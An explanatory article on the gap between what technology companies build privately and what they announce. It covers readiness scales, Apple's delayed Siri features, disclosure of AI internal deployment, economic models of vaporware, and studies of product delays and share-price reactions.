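# Does public progress lag private research? What large technology companies announce, show and keep to themselves

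## What does it mean for public progress to lag private research?

Technology companies develop products in private and choose when to tell the public about them. Outsiders can therefore think a company's technology is less advanced than it is, or more advanced. Some companies have kept working machines and software secret for years, while others have announced products that did not yet work. If such a product arrives very late or never, people in the industry call it *vaporware*, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

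People who say that public progress lags private research usually mean that laboratories have hidden technology some way ahead of anything on sale. That may be true of some companies but badly wrong about others. Finding out requires separate terms for the several senses in which a product can "exist" long before anyone can buy it.

### From research result to release

A product usually begins with a research result, which shows that a method works in principle. Engineers then build a prototype, a rough version that uses the method. In an *internal demonstration*, the product does the claimed task in front of the company's own staff. *Internal deployment* begins when staff use it for real work. The company also announces the product, and the announcement is a *preannouncement* if nobody outside the company can yet buy or use it. The company may hold a *public demonstration*, where outsiders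 watch the product do the task. *Release* is the first date on which outside customers can use it.

Government agencies have long graded the technical part of this sequence by technology readiness level, from 1 to 9. *Technology Readiness Levels*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, puts preliminary research at level 1 and laboratory demonstrations at around level 4. A technology at level 9 has operated successfully as part of a product in its intended setting.

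*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to software that learns from data. It rates a system only as mature as its least mature part, so a product built on an excellent research result can still be far from ready. Any change to a deployed system sends it back to the integration stage or earlier. Teams also commonly pause a project that has passed its proof-of-concept review until a better time to commit people and money. A company can therefore hold working technology for years without having decided to keep it secret.

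These scales describe the technology, not what a company has said about it, so a company can announce a product at level 2 or at level 9. Outsiders can also start using a technology before it reaches level 9. *Technology Research Software* (2026) applies the levels to programs written for research. It puts a first prototype at level 3 and a beta version, which is unfinished but which outsiders may try, at level 6.

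The meaning of "internal deployment" also varies. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a developer may use an AI system in-house before releasing it, or keep it in-house permanently. The usual definition, which goes back to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), covers only systems that a developer reserves for itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops that condition, since a model doing sensitive work inside a company may also be on sale outside it. The wider definition is better here because the comparison depends on when staff began to rely on a system, and that date is the same whether or not customers have it too.

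So there are two clocks. One records when the technology works, the other when the company speaks, and nothing forces them to agree.

### Private lead and slip

The *private lead* is the time between a capability working inside a company and outsiders learning that it works. In practice one takes the date of the company's first public claim and subtracts the date on which the thing first worked:

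private lead = date of public claim − date it first worked inside

The result is positive when the technology came first and negative when the announcement did. The *slip* is a separate quantity, the time between the date a company promised and the date it delivered:

slip = actual release date − promised release date

This example gives two possible histories of a fictional product, an earpiece that translates speech as the wearer hears it. All dates fall on the first of the month.

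| Event | Built first | Announced first |
|---|---|---|
| Research result | March 2021 | March 2021 |
| Prototype | January 2022 | September 2022 |
| First successful internal demonstration | June 2022 | March 2023 |
| Internal deployment | February 2023 | December 2023 |
| Announcement | June 2024 | June 2022 |
| Public demonstration | June 2024 | April 2024 |
| Passes the company's tests for sale | November 2024 | November 2024 |
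| Promised release | October 2024 | June 2023 |
| Actual release | December 2024 | December 2024 |
| **Private lead** | **+24 months** | **−9 months** |
| **Slip** | **2 months** | **18 months** |

Customers get the same earpiece on the same day in both histories. But in the built-first history, anyone following the news would have underrated the company for two years. In the announced-first history, they would have overrated it for nine months, from June 2022 to March 2023, and might then have underrated it. By the summer of 2023 the promised date had passed and no earpiece had appeared, so a reasonable person could have given up on it, although it had been translating speech privately since March.

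The lead can be negative because it is measured to the date when the company says something works, which may be before it does. A stricter measure uses the date of the public demonstration instead, which gives leads of 24 and 13 months. That lead can never be negative, since a demonstration requires something that already works. But the date of the claim is the right one for measuring how far a claim ran ahead of the facts, which is what the negative numbers show.

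A company that names no date cannot slip, however long the work takes. Apple adopted something like this policy in 2025 for its delayed improvements to Siri, its voice assistant. *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) reports that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the company would give no date until the new version did more in-house than demonstrate well. A small slip is therefore weak evidence of good engineering, because the company may only have waited to name a date.

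### Gruber's scale of how real a claim is

Readiness levels are of little use to people outside a company, who cannot inspect its technology. John Gruber proposed a scale for outsiders in March 2025, after Apple postponed the Siri features. *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino*, published on his Apple weblog Daring Fireball, lists four stages of "realness", plus a level 0 for features that a company has never demonstrated. A company may have released a *concept video* of a level 0 feature, which is a film of how a product is meant to behave and does not prove that a working version exists. The last column below is an inference from Gruber's levels and not part of them.

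| Level | What outsiders have seen | The least that must exist inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A statement or a concept video | An idea |
| 1 | Company staff demonstrating the feature to the press | A version that does a prepared task in staff hands |
| 2 | Invited outsiders trying it briefly, under supervision | A version that survives a guided tour |
| 3 | A beta that people run on their own devices, unsupervised | A version that runs in ordinary conditions, faults included |
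| 4 | The shipped product | Something the company is willing to sell |

Evidence at the lower levels is weaker than it seems. In 2007 a few reporters handled prototype iPhones, which is level 2, but some of the "apps" were only screenshots. A good question can make a demonstration more informative. In June 2024 Gruber watched an Apple employee use an AI tool to make a draft email friendlier, and asked whether the rewritten text came out the same for each group of journalists. The employee said no, then ran it again, and a few words changed. This kind of software varies its output from run to run, so the change was good evidence that the program was running live.

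Gruber's levels grade what outsiders have seen, so they set a minimum for what exists inside a company but no maximum. Gruber wrote that the state of a level 0 feature is "unknowable": it might be almost ready to show, half built, complete but prone to crashing, or only an idea. Apple later insisted that its film of the Siri features showed real working software. The commentary *Apple’s Spin on AI and iPadOS Multitasking* (2025) observes that this does not contradict Gruber's grade, because the press had still seen only a packaged video.

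Some filmed demonstrations fall between levels 0 and 1. Apple again showed recorded demonstrations at its 2026 developers' conference, but Daring Fireball's *Apple’s WWDC AI Demos Were Real and in Real Time* (2026) reports that the company shot them in single, unedited takes while a presenter operated the phone. This rules out splicing together the good moments, but the crew could still have discarded any number of takes.

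### Three standards of "working"

The private lead starts on the day the technology "works", and most of the difficulty in measuring it is deciding what that word means. Even official scales define a demonstration differently. In the *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Scale* from ISED, Canada's industry department, a prototype reaches level 6 by performing in a realistic laboratory or a simulated setting, and level 7 requires a demonstration in real operating conditions. Level 7 in the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* requires only a full-scale prototype in a "relevant environment", so two engineers could both report a level 7 demonstration and mean different things.

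At least three standards are used to judge a consumer product. The weakest is one success on a prepared example, a stricter one is reliable performance on whatever staff ask of it, and the strictest of these is readiness for millions of strangers. If a system succeeds on two requests in three, each independent of the last, a presenter who may try five times has a 99.6 per cent chance of at least one success, while a user who makes five requests has only a 13 per cent chance of seeing all five succeed. Even a system that fails nine times in ten has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. A system that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time still fails ten thousand times a day if customers make ten million requests a day.

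The two-in-three figure comes from an Apple staff meeting in March 2025. Bloomberg obtained an account of it, which The Edge Malaysia carried as *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). The Siri executive Robby Walker showed staff examples of the delayed features working, but said that they worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time and judged them not ready for the public. The features therefore met the weakest standard and failed the other two.

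The private lead can be positive or negative depending on which standard is used. In the earpiece's built-first history, the lead was 24 months counted from the first successful internal demonstration, and 16 months counted from internal deployment, when staff could depend on it. Counted from the day the earpiece passed the company's tests for sale, the lead was *minus* five months, because the company announced it in June and did not have a saleable one until November. In the announced-first history, the three figures are −9, −18 and −29 months. To interpret a claim that a company is "two years ahead of what it shows", readers first need to know which of these dates the speaker is counting from.

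### Records of what existed inside

Outsiders can usually date an announcement to the day, but internal dates are harder to get and come from records that vary widely in quality.

Court cases produce the best evidence of what companies keep private. Witnesses testify under oath, the other side can confront them with their own emails, and a judge may publish the result. *I'm an Apple Fan in 2025* (2025) quotes a long-time Apple enthusiast who described being shocked by the inside details that emerged from Epic Games's suit against the company. But litigation covers only the matters in dispute, often years afterwards, and the lawyers on each side pick the documents that help them.

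Filings are better evidence than press releases because false statements in them carry legal penalties, but companies draft them cautiously and the public does not see all of them. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that these summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test data, and are not independently checked. They therefore give outsiders almost no help in working out when a company developed a capability.

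AI developers also publish system cards, long documents on what a model can do and how they tested it, which sometimes give exact internal dates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company held back from general release, dates the first internal use to 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared on 7 April. There is little reason to doubt such a date, because others in the company could contradict it. But cards can leave out other information. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use, and they list sound commercial reasons for saying little. For instance, competitors could learn about a new training run well before release from details of a model's family or computing budget.

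A company's later admissions about its private work are most believable when they embarrass it. In 2025 Federighi told Ulanoff that Apple had a first version of the new Siri working in-house as the 2024 announcement approached, and that months of further work never brought it up to the necessary quality. The second statement is believable because it embarrassed Apple. The first helped Apple defend itself, and it doesn't specify when the software worked or how well. The Edge Malaysia repeats Bloomberg's earlier reporting that Apple had only a "barely working prototype" at the time. The two accounts may describe the same software by different standards, but no public evidence settles whether they do.

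Leaks like Bloomberg's can be the quickest way to learn what happens inside a company, and this one is unusually specific, with a named speaker and a success rate. But the people who passed it on stayed anonymous, Apple declined to comment on the meeting, and readers can't know what the sources left out. A leak is more credible once a later admission agrees with it, as Federighi's did about quality.

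Outsiders whom a company lets in may provide a newer kind of record. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the company's models and safeguards from within. The pilot has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, resolving disputes and publishing results. Such assessors can see what a system card omits, but because they focus on safety, they may mention only in passing when a capability first worked.

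## Why do companies announce some products early and hide others?

Good records can show when a company announced a product and what it had built by then, but they rarely show why it chose that moment. Since the 1980s economists have built models of the choice, in which a company, its customers and its rivals act in turn, each knowing only part of the facts. Announcing a product costs little in itself, and the company benefits if others respond in its favor, for example if customers put off a purchase or a rival gives up on a project. The company does better to stay silent when the news would lead them to act against its interests.

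### Making customers wait

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) presents an influential early model of goods with *network effects*, which become more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones, as telephones and operating systems do. In the model, an old technology already has users, known as its *installed base*, and a company is about to release a new technology that is incompatible with it. Customers arrive over time and must choose between the two.

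When a company announces a product before its release, some customers wait for it, so the new technology has a group of users on its first day. Without the announcement, everyone who arrived before the release would buy the old technology and enlarge its user base.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the announcement alone can decide which product wins. Ten customers arrive each month, and the new product goes on sale after six months. To a buyer, the old product is worth 50 and the new one 90, plus 1 for each person already using that product.

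| On release day | No announcement | Announcement after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the old product | 60 | 30 |
| Users of the new product | 0 | 30 |
| Value of the old product to the next customer | 110 | 80 |
| Value of the new product to the next customer | 90 | 120 |

The announcement leads the next customer to buy the new product instead of the old one. Whichever product that customer buys, everyone afterwards buys it too, because each purchase widens the gap between the two. But waiting makes sense only for people who expect others to wait, since anyone who waited alone would find 59 users on the old product and none on the new. The announcement therefore works partly because customers know that others have heard it.

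The first thirty buyers lose from this because their network stops growing. Farrell and Saloner call such users "stranded". Later customers gain 10 each. But if the new product's own value were 75 instead of 90, it would still win after an announcement, by 105 to 80, and every later customer would be 5 worse off than if the company had kept quiet. Farrell and Saloner conclude that even a truthful announcement can raise or lower welfare. They also find that the old technology's supplier can permanently shut out a newcomer with a temporary price cut.

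A 2003 study by Dranove and Gandal provides some evidence of the freezing effect in a real market. It found that the advance announcement of DIVX, a rival video disc format, slowed the adoption of DVD, although DVD still won.

Farrell and Saloner considered only truthful announcements. Once a company can lie, customers have to decide whether to believe it.

### When honesty pays

In the 1960s IBM announced its System/360 computers long before customers could buy them, and the US government accused it of doing so to hurt competitors. In a 1983 book on the case, Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood argued that the market would deter such behaviour, because a company that broke its promises would lose credibility and sales. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005), a working paper from the Norwegian research institute SNF, turned this argument into a model.

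The basic trade-off fits on one line:

lying pays if gain now > weight on the future × chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose, for illustration, that a company gains 10 from a false announcement and loses 25 if it is exposed, which happens half the time. The expected loss is 12.5, so the company is better off being honest. If it gives future losses only 0.7 of the weight of present gains, the expected loss falls to 8.75 and lying becomes the better choice. The two options break even at a weight of 0.8.

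The figure of 25 is simply assumed here. Choi and colleagues instead derive the cost of exposure from how customers react. Their model has four steps:

1. The company learns whether its next product will be good or poor. Customers do not know.
2. The company announces "good" or "poor".
3. Each customer either buys an existing product from someone else or waits. Nobody can do both.
4. The new product goes on sale and everyone sees its quality.

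The sequence then repeats with a second product. Companies differ in research ability, defined as the chance that any given product of theirs turns out good. Each company knows its own ability, while customers know only how ability varies across companies.

It is easiest to solve the model from the end. In the second round the company has no later customers to worry about and wants people to wait whatever it has built. It would say "good" every time, so customers ignore the announcement and rely on what the first round taught them about the company's ability. In the first round, a company with a good product simply says so. A company with a poor one tells the truth only if:

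weight on the future × extra customers who will wait next time if it is honest × expected profit from each of them ≥ extra customers a lie would attract now × profit from each of them

A company with greater research ability expects more profit per customer in the next round, so it loses more with each customer who leaves. Companies above a certain level of ability therefore admit when their product is poor, while those below it always promise a good one.

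Getting caught lying about a poor product hurts a company because customers start to doubt its ability, not because they expect it to lie again. They reason that only a company confident about its next product would admit that this one is poor.

As an illustration, suppose that ability and the cost of waiting are both spread evenly, that a good product earns twice as much per customer as a poor one, and that the future counts for six-sevenths as much as the present. The model's cut-off is then one half. Customers who hear "good" see a 57 per cent chance that the product is good, compared with 50 per cent if the company could not announce at all. After a broken promise, they give the company's next product only a 22 per cent chance of being good. After an honest admission they give it 67 per cent, the same as after a kept promise of a good product.

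Fisher and colleagues were therefore partly right that reputation keeps companies honest. It works for some, but with two rounds of equal size, the least able companies always have a reason to lie. All of them might tell the truth if the second market were much larger or if there were many more rounds. Choi and colleagues also show that customers as a group are better off when companies are allowed to make announcements, even false ones, because customers discount what they hear and still learn something.

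That last result depends on there being no network effects. When network effects exist, even well-informed customers can strand earlier buyers, as in Farrell and Saloner's model. *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2019) covers this case, allows for false announcements, and discusses when they might break competition law.

### Announce, bluff or surprise

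Rivals listen to announcements too. Ofek and Ergin Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, suddenware, and trueware*, model an established company, the incumbent, that wants to keep a rival out of a new market. Neither company knows whether the market is worth entering, and each does its own private research. The incumbent develops a product only if its research is favourable. It then either announces a product, possibly one it has no plan to develop, or says nothing. The rival observes the announcement or silence and decides how much to invest in its own version.

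When an incumbent announces a product, investing becomes less attractive to a rival because it would have to share the market. But the announcement is also evidence that the market is good, which encourages the rival to invest. Which effect is stronger depends on how well the incumbent can forecast.

In this example, the market is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good market is worth 100 to a rival that has it alone and 20 to a rival that shares it. A weak forecaster recognises a good market 20 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent, and neither ever mistakes a worthless market for a good one. For simplicity, the rival has no research of its own and the incumbent's projects always succeed. The table gives the rival's expected prize, which the incumbent wants to be low.

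| What the rival concludes | Incumbent is a weak forecaster | Incumbent is a strong forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the incumbent would have behaved the same way whatever its research found | 42 | 14 |
| The incumbent is coming, so the market is good | 20 | 20 |
| The incumbent is not coming, because its research was unfavourable | 44 | 9 |

A company that forecasts poorly does best by always announcing. The rival knows that the announcement may be a bluff and learns nothing from it, which leaves the rival's expected prize at 42. Silence would raise it to 44, because the rival would expect to have the market to itself and would lower its opinion of the market only slightly. Ofek and Ergin Turut call this a "vaporware" strategy. They use the word more narrowly than usual, because here the company may not intend to deliver.

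If a strong forecaster announced a product and its rival believed the announcement, this would confirm that the market is good and raise the prize from 14 to 20. The company therefore says nothing even when it is developing the product, and surprises everyone at release. This is called "suddenware". As a result, the public doesn't see some of the products that exist, and the companies hiding them are those that best understand their markets.

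Truthful announcement, or "trueware", becomes the best choice when a strong forecaster also has much to gain from customers who wait to buy its new product. In the paper's *Technical Appendix* (2012), these customers wait only if they are sure that the product is coming. A company with a real project announces it because winning their business is worth informing its rival. A company without one keeps quiet, even if nobody punishes lies, because a false announcement would raise the rival's expected prize from 9 to 20.

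According to the appendix, either bluffing or honesty can be stable when forecasting is weak and the gains from waiting customers are large. If companies can also pay for better market research, the incumbent buys it when it is cheap and then either announces truthfully or stays silent. Bluffing remains an option when good research is expensive.

These results best fit a company that expects no lasting harm from a broken promise. A company that sells to the same customers year after year should bluff less than the model predicts. Leaks also matter. In one extension of the model, the rival can wait for the incumbent's real plans to leak, but risks reaching the market late.

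### What speaking early can cost

A new product can take sales from a company's existing ones, which is called *cannibalisation*, and an announcement can cause this months before the new product is on sale. The standard example is Osborne Computer. According to *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, 2004), the company announced its next computer too soon, customers stopped buying the current models, cash ran short, and Osborne filed for bankruptcy. Companies that fear cannibalisation may say nothing, or announce a product only shortly before releasing it.

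A newcomer with nothing on sale has no existing sales to lose by announcing a new product early, but the announcement can provoke the incumbent. In a 2004 model by Gerlach, an announcement gives the incumbent time to cut its prices and sign up customers before the newcomer arrives, so the newcomer may prefer to keep quiet.

Announcing first can also help a rival design a better product. *Strategic Preannouncements of Innovations*, by Bao, Dawid and Tellis, starts from evidence that announcements shape what customers want, especially when the product is of a new kind. The company that announces gains this influence, but it has to commit to a design before it knows customers' tastes, and it loses money and credibility if it changes course later. A silent competitor can wait to see what customers want and then build for them. In the model, when only one of two equally expert companies announces,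 the silent one ends up with the better market position and the higher profit.

Their example is Apple's Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer from 1993. Before its release, Apple said it could read handwriting that even its owner could not, a claim Bao and colleagues call a bluff. Press coverage then showed that people cared more about wireless communication, and Apple relabelled the device a "communications assistant" before launch. The example shows a drawback of committing early, but also a benefit, because Apple learned what people wanted by announcing the product.

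In other models, companies stay silent only under some conditions. *Platform Preannouncement Strategies* studies platforms that need both users and outside developers, such as games consoles. Competing platforms stay silent if customers have only weak preferences between them, and make formal announcements if preferences are strong. In *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* (Mukherjee, 2017), an incumbent with a promising project announces it only if doing so would leave the public moderately confident that it will succeed, and stays silent if public confidence would be very low or very high.

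Mukherjee contrasts two HP tablets. HP said little about its Slate 500 when Apple announced the iPad in 2010, and both customers and investors reacted badly. In 2011, HP responded to the iPad 2 by announcing the TouchPad with specific features, and some HP customers put off switching. The products also differed, so these two launches cannot show that the announcement made the difference. Mukherjee also leaves bluffing out of the model, arguing that journalists and social media now make it too damaging. They may deter outright lies, but they did not stop Apple from presenting Siri features in 2024, long before the features were good enough to release.

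Competition can also push companies to exaggerate their plans. *Preannouncing competitive decisions in oligopoly markets* (Corona and Nan, 2013) models two companies that can announce their plans before acting on them. If demand is fairly predictable, both make exaggerated announcements. When they compete on how much to produce, each hopes that announcing a large output will persuade the other to cut back. Both end up producing more than they would have without announcements. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company acts sensibly but both do worse.

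Some companies have to announce products early because other businesses build on them. Developers write applications for an operating system months before its release, relying on the features and dates the company has promised. Wu and colleagues report that when the system is late, those developers may have to make their budgets last 6 to 18 months longer. Powerful partners can punish the company for the delay, but small ones that depend on it mostly cannot.

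### Do dominant companies bluff most?

Many people think of vaporware as something big companies use against competitors. In a 1995 ruling on Microsoft, Judge Stanley Sporkin warned that the company could unfairly protect its dominant position with "aggressive preannouncements" whenever a better competing product appeared. A dominant company's announcements reach more customers, who have more reason to believe that it can deliver.

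Bao (2008), in *Vaporware*, reaches the opposite conclusion, finding that a misleading announcement is optimal only for a company with a low enough market share, and only if the promised improvement is large enough. Such an announcement hurts rivals by stopping people from buying their products, but it also stops people from buying the company's own current product.

When a company with a large market share announces a product early, it delays more of its own sales and fewer of its rivals' than a company with a small share would. Suppose 100 people are about to buy, and an announcement makes 20 per cent of each company's customers wait. If the announcing company has a tenth of the market, 2 of its own customers wait and 18 of its rivals' do. If it has four-fifths of the market, 16 of its own wait and 4 of its rivals' do.

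But a dominant company might gladly postpone 16 of its own sales, most of which it will probably make later, to freeze 4 that would have started a competing network. Bao's argument is therefore most convincing where network effects are weak, but Judge Sporkin was writing about operating systems, where they are strong.

Evidence on what companies do gives Bao some support. A 1988 survey by Eliashberg and Robertson found that large companies were less likely to preannounce, because they feared losing sales of their existing products and facing antitrust action. Nicholas Katzenbach, who led IBM's defence against an antitrust suit, recalled that its senior executives in the 1970s carried two briefcases, one for business and one for the lawsuit. Bayus, Jain and Rao later found fewer long delays at larger companies. None of this measures lying directly, because a company that announces less often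 could still bluff in a larger share of its announcements.

Which market a company dominates also matters. In one of the clearest cases of freezing in Wu and colleagues' paper, IBM announced a disk-drive system for mainframe computers and flattened EMC's sales. IBM was a giant, but EMC led that market, so IBM had the reputation of a large company while risking only the smaller sales of a challenger. Neither Bao's model nor the popular belief quite describes that combination.

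The other models make different predictions about who bluffs. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies with poor research ability bluff, and in Ofek and Ergin Turut's, incumbents that forecast their markets badly do. A company's size doesn't show whether it has either weakness, so dominance is a poor guide to whether an announcement is false.

### Optimistic engineers and impatient investors

In models of bluffing, a false announcement is a decision to deceive. The company in Choi and colleagues' model already knows how good its product will be, and the incumbent in Ofek and Ergin Turut's model knows whether it intends to develop one. Real managers often know much less. If a product needs ten independent parts, each with a 90 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten are ready is only 35 per cent. A manager whose ten engineers are all confident can promise a date in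 good faith but will probably miss it.

Customers find it hard to tell this kind of mistake from a lie. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) studies a player who announces a plan and follows it whenever possible. Because following the plan is sometimes impossible, the player's reputation can worsen on average, even though every announcement was sincere. A careful company may respond by not naming dates.

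Widespread optimism also makes lies harder to detect, because customers who expect every schedule to slip have less reason to read a missed date as deceit. In the earlier example, reducing the chance of exposure from 50 to 30 per cent lowers a liar's expected loss from 12.5 to 7.5. Even a company that values the future as highly as the present then gains by lying.

Haste makes the problem worse. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which about a quarter of preannouncements were responses to a competitor's announcement or release. They point out that a company rushing to respond may announce a product before working out the details. This can happen without anyone in the company holding a false belief about the product, because the company may not have settled on a plan yet.

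Most of these models leave out investors and treat the company as a single decision-maker weighing present profits against future ones. Executives may care more about this quarter's share price or the next round of funding, which means they put a lower weight on the future. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.7 was low enough to make lying the better choice. A company with six months of cash left has even less reason to protect its long-term reputation.

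It is less clear that investors reward early announcements. Wu and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Koku, in which share prices rose after product announcements that came with detailed information but not after preannouncements as such. Investors do punish delays. In a 1997 study by Hendricks and Singhal, companies that admitted missing a release date lost an average of 5.25 per cent of their market value. An executive who announces a product early to please investors may therefore gain little, and lose more if the product is late.

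## How often do preannounced products arrive late?

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao compared the promised and actual introduction dates of 123 key software products preannounced between 1985 and 1995. According to Wu and colleagues, the study found that 47 per cent of them were more than three months late.

A product that came out ten weeks late counts as on time by this measure, so the share that missed its date by any amount was probably higher. The choice of key products may also have affected the rate, because major software tends to be complicated. With only 123 products, the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 38 to 56 per cent, even if they were a random sample.

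### Bluffs and honest mistakes

Bayus and colleagues wanted to know whether some of these delays were deliberate. In their model, a company knows how costly its product will be to develop, but a potential rival does not. A company with low costs can release its product early, and a rival that expects this may give up on a similar product. A company with high costs also wants the rival to give up, so it may promise an equally early date and then miss it.

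A false release date can deter a rival only if enough companies give true ones. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by competing against a company that ships late and lose 10 against one that ships on time. It will stay out of the market only if it thinks more than half of the companies promising early dates will keep them.

The overall rate of delay cannot show how many announcements were bluffs, because it also depends on how often honest companies are late. Suppose that bluffers run more than three months late nine times in ten, and that the overall rate is 47 per cent. If honest companies run that late 40 per cent of the time, about one announcement in seven was a bluff. If they do so only 30 per cent of the time, the share is more than one in four. If they do so 47 per cent of the time, there need not have been any bluffs.

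Bayus and colleagues looked at which companies were late and whether the pattern fitted their model, and concluded that some software companies used vaporware to discourage rivals. But this kind of test is weak evidence of intent, since small companies may have had more long delays either because they had less reputation to lose by bluffing or because they had fewer engineers to rescue a late project.

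Release dates don't show what managers believed when they announced a product. Wu and colleagues note that deliberate vaporware is hard to prove without direct evidence, such as internal emails or a meeting transcript.

### Which products run late

Wu and colleagues surveyed 1,252 managers, typically heads of marketing, at computer hardware, software and telecommunications businesses with at least 250 staff. Of the 201 who replied, 113 gave usable answers about their latest preannouncement from the previous two years. About 70 per cent of those products had missed their dates. The delays averaged 9.3 weeks, and the longest was a year.

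Managers who replied late gave similar answers to those who replied early, which is weak evidence that the respondents were representative. But five in six managers never replied, and those with an embarrassing delay had a reason not to. The two-year window also excludes the longest delays, since a product announced eighteen months ago cannot yet be two years late.

The researchers then related the length of each delay to seven features of the product and company. They used a Tobit model, a form of regression suited to data with many zeros (here, the products that arrived on time). Delays were longer for more innovative products and for those the company had announced to answer or forestall a competitor. They were shorter when senior managers insisted on punctuality, and above all when departments coordinated well. Wu and colleagues cite the case of Monarch Computer, which promised textile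 companies a new knitting machine within six months without considering how long its software would take to write.

Dominant companies and those with powerful partners were also more punctual, but the evidence is weaker. Chance alone would produce a result as strong as either about one time in twelve. The coordination result is also open to doubt, because the same managers reported the delays and rated their companies. Those whose products were late may have rated coordination as poor for that reason.

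Wu and colleagues had expected the fear of cannibalisation to make companies hurry, but products that threatened sales of an existing one were delayed more. They suggest that as the date approaches, managers grow reluctant to replace a product that sells well with an untested one. They cite IBM, which developed a simpler kind of processor design, known as RISC, but put off using it and lost ground to competitors.

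Berchicci, King and Tucci (2008), in *The Strategic Determinants of Tardy Entry*, found the opposite for disk drives. When companies began making drives in a size new to them, those with a large share of the market for the previous size, which had the most sales to lose, promised later dates and were also more likely to keep them. The study covered 109 such cases from 1976 to 1995. It relied mainly on an annual trade report, compiled under one person's supervision, rather than on managers' memories.

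Berchicci and colleagues think the two studies' results may differ because Wu and colleagues did not account for how ambitious each promised date was. In the disk-drive data, companies were more likely to be late if they promised earlier dates than their competitors, had more advanced technology, or were attempting a bigger technical jump. Companies that also sold other kinds of product were more punctual, which fits the idea that a broken promise does more harm to a company with more customers to disappoint.

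The three counts use different definitions of "late":

| Study | Sample | Counts as late | Share late | Average delay among late products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayus and colleagues | 123 software products | More than three months | 47% | More than three months, by definition |
| Wu and colleagues | 113 hardware, software and telecoms products | Any delay (the shortest was a week) | About 70% | 9.3 weeks |
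| Berchicci and colleagues | 109 entries into new disk-drive sizes | At least a month | About 35% | 10 months |

The 35 per cent figure comes from dividing the average delay across all the disk drives, 3.5 months, by the average across the late ones, 10 months. Disk-drive makers therefore missed their dates about half as often as the companies in the survey, but their delays were much longer. Syquest, for example, planned to ship its first drives in mid-1982 but had technical problems and shipped them in late 1983.

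A much higher figure comes from a 1995 survey by the Standish Group, in which 84 per cent of 8,000 US software projects did not finish on time, on budget and with every feature. The survey covered software projects whether or not they had been announced publicly, and a project could fail on cost alone.

### How share prices respond

Share prices can show how seriously investors take a delay. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) examined 101 companies that publicly admitted they would miss a promised date. They used an event study, which compares a share's movement around the news with the movement expected given the wider market. If a share that normally moves with the market falls 6 per cent while the market falls 1 per cent, the "abnormal" change is minus 5 per cent. The study found an abnormal fall of 5.25 per cent and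 an average loss of $119.3 million in 1991 dollars.

Hendricks and Singhal later studied more than 450 companies with delays between 1987 and 2003. According to Georgia Tech's *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches*, announcing a delay cut shareholder value by about 12 per cent on average. Over three years around the delay, return on sales fell by 1.5 to 3.1 per cent at the median company, but the mean fall was 12.6 to 19.6 per cent. A minority of companies with very poor results must account for much of that average. Some of them may have had late products partly because they were already in trouble.

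At the other extreme, *Stock Market Reaction to Preannouncements and New Product Introduction Delays* reports an average fall of only 0.98 per cent over three days, across 195 delays at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One late product probably matters less to a company of that size. Investors may also have partly expected the delay, so that the fall reflects only the surprise. If they already thought a delay 70 per cent likely, a fall of 0.98 per cent would mean that they put its full cost at about 3.3 per cent of the company's value. Consistent with this, Mitchell (2023) found in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays* that the first delay to Boeing's 787 airliner reduced the company's market value more than a later one did.

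Investors respond less clearly to the original promise. For 95 of the delays at S&P 500 companies, the researchers traced the earlier preannouncement and found a share-price rise of 0.52 per cent, which they could not distinguish from chance. All 95 products turned out to be late, so the result doesn't describe preannouncements in general.

Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) drew their sample from preannouncements by software and hardware companies. Share prices rose in the short term only when the company gave specific information about the product. Longer-term returns were positive for companies that kept updating the market on their progress. Both effects were stronger for more credible companies.

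An earlier version of the paper, *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value* (2006), identifies the method as a calendar-time portfolio. Researchers imagine an investor who holds shares in every company that has recently made a preannouncement, then compare the portfolio's monthly returns with those expected for its level of risk. This avoids treating several announcements from the same boom as independent evidence. The method does not show that the updates caused the gains, since companies whose projects are going well have more good news to share.

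Investors also seem to discount promises that a company could easily drop. Binghamton University describes a study of 149 products that companies preannounced and then launched between 2005 and 2018. If the preannouncement had committed the company to little, its shares generally rose when the product came out, possibly because investors had doubted the promise until then. If the preannouncement had involved a costly commitment, the launch usually made no significant difference to the share price.

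Investors are not necessarily good at judging individual products. Kirca, Talay and Akdeniz studied 208 vehicles that carmakers preannounced between 2001 and 2014. According to MSUToday (2017), investors' initial reactions correctly predicted a vehicle's later performance only 48 to 55 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

### What a missed date leaves open

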